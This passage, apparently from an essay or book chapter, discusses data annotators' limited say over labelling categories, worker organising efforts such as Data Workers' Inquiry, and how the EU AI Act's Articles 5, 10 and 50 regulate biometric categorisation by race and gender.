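Confidentiality was the most persistent obstacle. Managers in Buenos Aires wanted workers to learn from the wiki, but clients often asked managers to restrict access, so many pages were vague or closed to the workers they were meant for. When workers asked to be trusted with the full versions, the managers replied that the information was sensitive. In Sofia, the company had built a database of all its past projects that only managers and the clients concerned could see.

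The companies also controlled who took part in the research. The Buenos Aires management repeatedly declined to invite a client, and turned down a session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems. The Sofia company allowed a session without managers or clients, where the Syrian workers talked mainly about earning a living wage. They objected that the company divided a project's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, and that they had no influence over the team's size. The research would have missed much of this if it had ended with the managers' forms.

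Documentation can help a company in disputes with its client, though not workers in disputes with the company. Eva wanted a record of the agreed task so that clients couldn't add requirements later. If a client rejected work that followed its own written instructions, the Sofia company could point to them. This makes it a little harder for the client to change the definition of a correct label later, but it doesn't stop the client from starting with a bad definition.

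Projects can also give annotators more say from the start. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Jungs de Almeida et al., 2026) describes workshops in which journalists and activists annotated news stories about gender-related violence in several languages, over repeated rounds. The aim was to encourage discussion and weaken the usual ranking of whose knowledge counts. These participants brought expertise and a cause of their own. A freelancer paid per picture by a client in another country has much less bargaining power, so it is unclear how well the method would work in commercial annotation.

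### Organising for pay and for a say

Data workers have also organised outside their employers' control. In the Data Workers' Inquiry project, workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. The project takes its format from an inquiry that Karl Marx proposed in 1880, and uses research to organise workers as well as to learn about them. Miceli explains in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* that the project grew out of years of collecting data workers' stories, including those of Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labelled satellite images for drones. The request for information about clients matters because people might well refuse such work if they knew its purpose.

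Identifying the clients who order data work can take a research project. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a union of African content moderators worked for seven months with PersonalData.IO, a data rights organisation. Union members contributed what they knew about companies from experience, and a data scientist turned it into a map. The partners agreed on the budget, and the union distributed a questionnaire through its network. This approach can identify clients without their cooperation, but the map doesn't show why a client chose a particular list of races.

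For many of these groups, pay and working conditions are more urgent than the wording of categories. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, proper contracts and mental health support. The movement also covers much more than labelling. Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* counts checking a model's outputs as data work, along with content moderation, which can mean watching violent videos all day.

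Higher pay does not by itself give workers authority over categories, since a requester could double its rates and keep the same seven ethnicities. It may still help indirectly, because people who can afford to lose a task are freer to question it. A union that wanted both better pay and more say over categories could ask for a rule that lets annotators mark a face "no suitable category", with a short explanation, and still receive full payment. The requester would keep the final decision but could no longer withhold payment from workers for disagreeing. It would also have a count of the faces that its list didn't fit. None of these organisations appears to have won such a rule.

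### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the most direct legal limit on what developers may do with racial categories. Article 5 bans AI systems that use biometric data, such as facial images, to categorise individuals to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

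The ban constrains requesters in a way that no datasheet can. A shop in Sofia can't lawfully use a camera that sorts customers by race, even if the categories are well documented, a community wrote them and the classifier is accurate.

The ban applies to what an AI system does, however, so it doesn't cover most labelling, such as when a person picks "Korean" from a menu. Even where software does the categorising, Article 5 exempts "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". A developer could therefore label photographs with a race classifier to check whether a collection contains enough Black women. The exemption is sensible, since without it the ban could prevent some tests for discrimination. But it also means that the Act doesn't stop a requester from putting people into seven races in a dataset, provided that the requester obtained the pictures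 lawfully.

Gender isn't on the list in Article 5, so the article doesn't ban a classifier for labelling every passer-by male or female. The Act's preamble mentions sex as an example of a biometric category, so the legislators knew such systems existed. Article 50 requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it, except in some law enforcement uses. A shopper may learn from this notice that a camera system is classifying them by gender, but the notice gives them no way to correct the result.

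The Act imposes stricter duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", unless Article 5 already bans them. It is debatable whether gender is such an attribute. EU equality law prohibits sex discrimination, which suggests that it is, but the Act's preamble explains the phrase by referring to a list in EU data protection law that omits sex and gender.

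Article 10 sets out data-governance duties for high-risk systems trained on data. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must have suitable practices for design choices, the origin of the data, and annotation and labelling. It must examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if no other method would be effective and it follows strict safeguards.

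The duty most relevant to a list of categories is to formulate assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A provider that trained a system on observed gender would struggle to meet this duty if it described the labels simply as people's gender. By contrast, the requirement that data be free of errors could reinforce the requester's authority if its own guidelines define what counts as an error.

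The Act requires providers to describe in technical documentation where their data came from and how it was labelled, and it calls these descriptions "datasheets". Providers must show the documentation to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Annotators have no right to read it, and Article 10 doesn't require anyone to consult them or the people in the pictures. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so many academic face datasets fall outside these duties until a company uses them in a product.

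The start date for the high-risk duties is less settled than that for the ban. Under the 2024 text, the duties would apply to biometric systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest. Whether Article 10 applies to these systems in December 2026 depends on the date in the amended text.

If the Sofia client placed the same order today, annotators could still label the faces with its seven ethnicities, subject to data protection law. The client could use those labels to check whether its phone software recognised some groups less well than others. Software that told the phone's owner the race of each person in a photograph would probably be illegal, though the product could still use the two options for sex.
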